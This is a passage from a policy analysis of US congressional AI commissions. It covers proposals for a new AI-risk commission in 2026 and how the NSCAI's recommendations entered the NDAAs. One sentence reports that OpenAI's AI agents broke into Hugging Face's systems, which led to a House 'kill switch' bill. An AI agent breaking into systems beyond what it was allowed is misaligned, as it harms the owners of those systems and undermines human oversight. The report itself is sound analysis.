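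Some influential Democrats, whose party won both chambers in November, want something similar. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee on AI as part of his campaign to lead the Senate. In a letter to Van Hollen and his rival, Chuck Schumer, Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee in the Senate alone.

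A committee would lack the independence that Tama considers essential to a commission's influence. Hickenlooper wrote that his version could help make Democrats "the party Americans trust", which would give Republicans little reason to support its findings. In 2011, Congress asked a joint committee of twelve legislators to reduce the deficit, but they could not agree on a plan, even though Congress had guaranteed a vote on any plan they approved.

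Either body would also have to decide how openly to work. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticized Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's earlier work on AI in private. Rotenberg had made this argument before, when he led EPIC in its lawsuit against the NSCAI.

### Warnings without a disaster

Baird compares the present to the end of the Cold War and the aftermath of 11 September. But Tama's definition of a crisis requires a disaster or a government scandal, so a warning does not qualify. A commission on AI risk would probably count as an agenda commission, a type whose recommendations are adopted less often.

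The warnings have reached Congress. After insiders at the AI company Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a Senate vote on their AI bill. But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), published the same day, reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

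In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members responded with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. The break-in was closer to Tama's idea of a crisis than a warning is, but it caused nothing like the loss of life that preceded the 9/11 Commission.

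Elections can create pressure too. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been angry about electricity prices and had no opinion on a loss of control over AI. A commission could also influence a future president. President Bush gave the Iraq Study Group a cool reception in 2006, but Tama found that it shaped Barack Obama's platform on Iraq as he began his presidential campaign.

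Political pressure in late 2026 is therefore stronger than it was when Congress created the NSCAI, but probably weaker than it would be after a disaster. Hart-Rudman suggests another reason to start now: a commission can have a plan ready before a disaster makes politicians want one. Having a plan ready would help little if the first AI disaster were too severe to recover from.

### Whether the precedents were fast enough

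| Commission | Created | Main report or proposal | First major law | Creation to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart-Rudman | 1998 | Early 2001 | November 2002 | About 4 years |
| 9/11 Commission | November 2002 | July 2004 | December 2004 | About 2 years |
| Solarium Commission | August 2018 | March 2020 | January 2021 | Almost 2½ years |

None of these commissions worked at the speed Baird wants. Congress did not create the 9/11 Commission until 14 months after the attacks. Baird's Cold War example, the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, reported in 1996, more than six years after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Tama cites research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, who found that the government left unimplemented the vast majority of intelligence commissions' proposals from the decade before 11 September.

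Baird's best example of speed is a task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when she was its chief executive. Within six months it had a plan for intelligence agencies to share information, and by her account agencies began adopting the plan before the 9/11 Commission took it up. But the task force was private, so it didn't need a statute or appointments by politicians. Its speed is a better reason to start a private study now than to expect a congressional commission to finish one by spring.

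Baird wanted advice ready for the new Congress by the spring of 2027. In late November 2026, senators were still discussing what kind of body to create. Even after Congress passes a charter, Montgomery told FDD, many commissions spend 12 to 18 months on setup work that should take two. A commission on AI risk could avoid a first report as thin as the NSCAI's if Congress counted the six months for that report from the commission's first meeting and lent it experienced staff from federal agencies. Its advice would then almost certainly arrive after the spring.

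## How NSCAI recommendations entered the defense bills

The NSCAI avoided late advice by issuing some recommendations before its final report. In *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners wrote that holding their ideas back for another year would not serve the national interest. According to *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020), they had chosen this approach in coordination with the House and Senate armed services committees. The committees that would have to act on the advice therefore knew roughly when to expect it.

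### From memo to bill

The commissioners released the first memo shortly after the President's budget request for FY2021, while Congress was beginning work on that year's bills. Under their spending proposals, new defense projects would have to draw on money already in the defense total, while civilian agencies would need increases. One appendix listed the amount for each agency, and another contained draft legislative language that the commission's staff had written mainly for the NDAA. The staff left the final wording to members of Congress and their lawyers.

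Some drafts were very specific. One would have had the Defense Department create a course on AI and software for its recruiters and hiring managers, at a cost of up to $2.5 million. The department would aim to certify 20 percent of them in the first year and eventually 80 percent. Another set a target of 20 days for granting an interim secret clearance to someone hired for an AI job. Proposals like these created little extra work for committee staff and gave few people a reason to object.

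The NSCAI had no legislators among its members, but James Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who had created it, were by 2020 the chairman and senior Republican of the House subcommittee responsible for military technology. The House Armed Services Committee's (2020) amendment list for the 1 July markup includes a package of NSCAI recommendations from each of them. Both packages were in a group of more than 50 amendments that also covered ammunition and protective equipment. At the committee's September hearing, Langevin said that the House bill contained 11 provisions based on the NSCAI's first memo, most of them about the AI workforce.

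Only the first memo arrived in time for the House committee's drafting. The second came later in July and had 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) added 66 more in October, after both chambers had passed their bills. Negotiators could still use some of these recommendations, but many had to wait for the next year's bill.

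### What Congress changed

President Trump vetoed the FY2021 NDAA over unrelated disputes, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The final law included several of the commission's proposals in a weaker or narrower form.

| Proposal | What the NSCAI asked for in March 2020 | What the FY2021 NDAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee on Emerging Technology | A committee established by law, with defense and intelligence officials as joint chairs | Allowed the Defense Secretary to create a committee of Pentagon officials |
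| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | A director who reports to the Defense Secretary or the Deputy Secretary | Made the director report to the Deputy Secretary for two years, with an option to continue |
| National AI Research Resource | A task force, followed by a five-year pilot | Created a task force to study and plan the resource |
| Review of expertise in buying AI | Reviews at the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and the FBI | Required a review at the Defense Department |

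The steering committee was meant to revive an earlier panel. From 2014 to 2018, the second-ranking officials of the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the national intelligence director's office led a group that pushed new technology through the Pentagon bureaucracy. Robert Work, the NSCAI's vice chairman, was Deputy Secretary of Defense for most of that time. The commissioners wanted the holders of the same three posts to lead the new committee. They acknowledged that the Pentagon and the intelligence director could set it up without Congress, but wanted a law so that the committee would survive changes of leadership.

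The law did not give them this protection. It says that the Defense Secretary "may" establish the committee, which the Secretary already had the power to do (ETO AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, 2021, in an online archive of AI legislation). Congress also left out the intelligence director's office, although Schmidt and his colleagues had objected to the same omission from the House bill in September.

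ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216* shows that Congress added the intelligence official a year later and made the three officials joint chairs, as the NSCAI had proposed. But Congress kept the word "may", so the committee was still optional. The amended section was due to expire on 1 October 2025.

The commission had more success with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to bring AI into military use. The center's director reported through the department's chief information officer. The commissioners thought the military services would take the center more seriously if its director answered to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. Congress required the director to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, as the commission's draft had allowed. The requirement lasted two years, after which the Deputy Secretary could choose to continue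 it.

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with other data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head also reported to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the department placed that office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which ended the direct reporting line that the NSCAI had wanted.

The National AI Research Resource was a plan to give university researchers access to computing power and government data that only large companies could otherwise afford. The commissioners asked for $25 million for the first year of a pilot and wanted a task force to finish its plan within 180 days. Congress created the task force but did not commit to the pilot. The task force began work in June 2021 and published its plan in January 2023, with an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden later ordered a pilot,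 which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024, almost four years after the commissioners had proposed one. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals to run a longer-term operations center.

The defense bill is better suited to directing the Pentagon than other agencies. The commissioners wanted four parts of government to check whether they had enough ethical, legal and technical experts to buy AI responsibly. Congress required this only of the Defense Department, even though Schmidt and his colleagues had asked it to extend the House provision to the others. The armed services committees can readily give orders to the Pentagon, but other committees oversee the FBI and Homeland Security and may resist provisions that affect their agencies.

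### The missing research money

The defense bill was even less suited to the commission's main spending request. In March 2020 the commissioners asked Congress to roughly double non-defense AI research to $2 billion for FY2021. The administration had requested $973 million for FY2020. The largest shares of the increase would have gone to the National Science Foundation ($450 million) and the Department of Energy ($300 million).

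The commissioners had evidence that researchers could use the money. In 2018 the National Science Foundation spent $165 million on core AI research and turned down another $185 million in highly rated proposals for lack of funds. President Trump had also promised in his budget to double non-defense AI research by 2022, but the budget would have cut total federal research by nine percent. The commissioners wanted the increase a year sooner and did not want agencies to fund it by cutting other research.

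The final NDAA authorized spending on civilian AI research, but only an appropriations act could supply the money. The increase apparently did not arrive on time, because the commission's final report set $2 billion as the target for 2022, a year later than the first memo had.

### The FY2022 bill and section 247

The commissioners had more time to prepare for the next defense bill. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in March 2021 that they would spend the commission's remaining time on implementation. They had drafted executive orders for the President and bill text for Congress. Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, said they would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

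Langevin and Stefanik again offered 11 amendments, all of them new proposals, and the House Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote. A statement from Langevin's office, archived by Vote Smart, describes three of them. One would have the Pentagon revise its science and technology strategy every four years and use it to inform the wider defense strategy. Another would create a chief digital recruiting officer, and a third called for a strategy on information operations. The final law included versions of at least the first two.

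Congress also made the Pentagon respond to the commission. Section 247 of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the Defense Secretary to report every year for two years on each NSCAI recommendation that concerned the department. The Secretary had to choose one of three answers:

- The department would carry out the recommendation. The report then had to include a plan, a timeline and any extra money or legal authority needed.
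- The recommendation was unwise or unworkable. The Secretary had to justify this conclusion.
- The department was already doing the same thing through separate work. This also needed a justification.

The Secretary had to brief the defense committees every year as well, and to tell them how much money each related project received.

Section 247 made the recommendations harder to ignore, though it did not force the Pentagon to adopt any of them. The third answer is especially useful for judging a commission because it identifies work the department had already begun. But the Pentagon was assessing its own conduct, and the law did not require it to publish the reports. Section 247 also did not apply to the civilian agencies, which would have had to carry out many of the commission's most expensive ideas.

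### The largest requests

Most of those ideas failed. Congress did not create the Technology Competitiveness Council, a White House body that the Vice President would have led, or the National Technology Foundation, a new funding agency. It did not pass the education law the commissioners had modelled on the National Defense Education Act of 1958, or offer green cards to everyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. Federal spending on non-defense AI research fell far short of the $32 billion a year the commissioners wanted by 2026.

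Congress kept mainly the name of the Digital Service Academy, which NSCAI had proposed as a new university. The FY2023 NDAA created the Defense Department's Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which pays for students to attend existing colleges in return for work at the department. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, counts this as an NSCAI recommendation that became law, along with a grant program to help American companies take part in setting international technical standards.

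Congress was more generous with microchips. The FY2021 NDAA authorized support for American chip factories, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for manufacturing and research, plus a tax credit. The NSCAI endorsed the original chips bill in its second memo, but legislators had introduced the bill a month earlier, in June 2020.

Some proposals did not need a law. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* urged the government to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China. Both countries tightened their export rules in 2023 after American pressure. A count of provisions in defense bills would miss this change, whether or not the commission influenced it.

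After the NSCAI closed in October 2021, Schmidt continued its work by founding and funding the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private nonprofit that publishes proposals on AI and other technologies. Bajraktari became its chief executive. Unlike the 9/11 Commission's Public Discourse Project, it mostly develops new recommendations. Because it is private, it does not have to open its meetings and records to the public, as the NSCAI had to.

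### The disputed totals

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives two very different measures of the commission's success. Tara Rigler, a former NSCAI spokesperson, told the newsletter that Congress had put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the FY2021 NDAA. The article also says that the commission's recommendations became part of "over 190 laws" in 2021, a figure apparently taken from a Wired story.

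The larger figure cannot be correct as written, because Congress enacted fewer than 190 laws on all subjects that year. It may have begun as a count of recommendations or of sections in bills that had not yet passed.

Rigler's figure of 19 is plausible, but it is hard to turn into an adoption rate. The commissioners had made more than 80 recommendations by September 2020 and added the 66 in October. Nineteen is about 24 percent of the September total and 13 percent of the combined total. Neither percentage is comparable with Tama's adoption rates, which leave out minor recommendations. In addition, many of the NSCAI's proposals were addressed to agencies and did not need a law.

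The total also depends on what counts as a recommendation. With Honor finds 45 in the final report, fewer than the commissioners counted in the October memo, probably because With Honor counted broader headings. Rigler's examples range from AI training for human resources staff to funding for non-defense AI research. Congress could order the training directly, but authorizing research funds only allowed a later act to provide them.

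### Whether the NSCAI caused the changes

Congress might have passed some of these provisions without the commission. The case that the commission influenced a provision is stronger if the law closely follows the commission's text, if the commission proposed it first, and if the sponsors credited the commission.

The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the FY2021 NDAA, does poorly on the last two tests. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and authorized several years of funding. Its aims overlap with the NSCAI's, so a generous count could include much of it. But the leaders of the House Science Committee introduced it as a separate bill on 12 March 2020. The NSCAI's first memo cites a web page dated 29 March, so the memo must have come out after the bill. At the July markup, Representative Kendra Horn proposed a National AI Initiative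 in her own amendment, and the committee's description of the amendment does not mention the NSCAI.

The commission can claim more credit for the research resource task force, which Congress included in the same act, but it was not the only source of the idea. The first memo notes that 22 universities, led by Stanford, had just made a similar proposal.

The evidence on the JAIC is also mixed. The law came after the commission's draft and closely resembles it. But Breaking Defense's *HASC Emerging Threats Bolsters JAIC* (2020) reported in June that the House subcommittee's own draft strengthened the center before Langevin and Stefanik offered their NSCAI packages. The subcommittee's staff could have taken the idea from the memo or come up with it themselves. The year before, Congress had given another Pentagon technology office a direct line to the Deputy Secretary, and the commissioners cited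 that decision as a precedent.

Langevin and Stefanik had an interest in crediting the NSCAI, since they had created it and its successes reflected well on them. Their staff also worked closely with the commission's, so an idea could have started in the subcommittee and come back to it as independent advice. Former staff may also give the commission too much credit. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in response to the NSCAI's concerns, but according to the commission's second memo, the department had already proposed the bureau.

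An amendment may draw on the NSCAI's work without crediting it. At the July markup, Representative Jackie Speier offered an amendment to measure and reward programming skills among troops and civilian staff. The NSCAI had recommended much the same thing in March, but the committee's description of her amendment does not mention the recommendation.

The evidence of the commission's influence is strongest for the workforce provisions. Its staff drafted the legislative text for an AI course for Pentagon recruiters in March 2020, and a matching section appeared in the House bill a few months later. Langevin credited the commission with most of that year's workforce package, and Rigler listed the training among the recommendations that became law. Few other groups were likely to be asking Congress for such a course. The larger programs for research and microchips had other powerful supporters,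 so Congress might well have passed them without the NSCAI.
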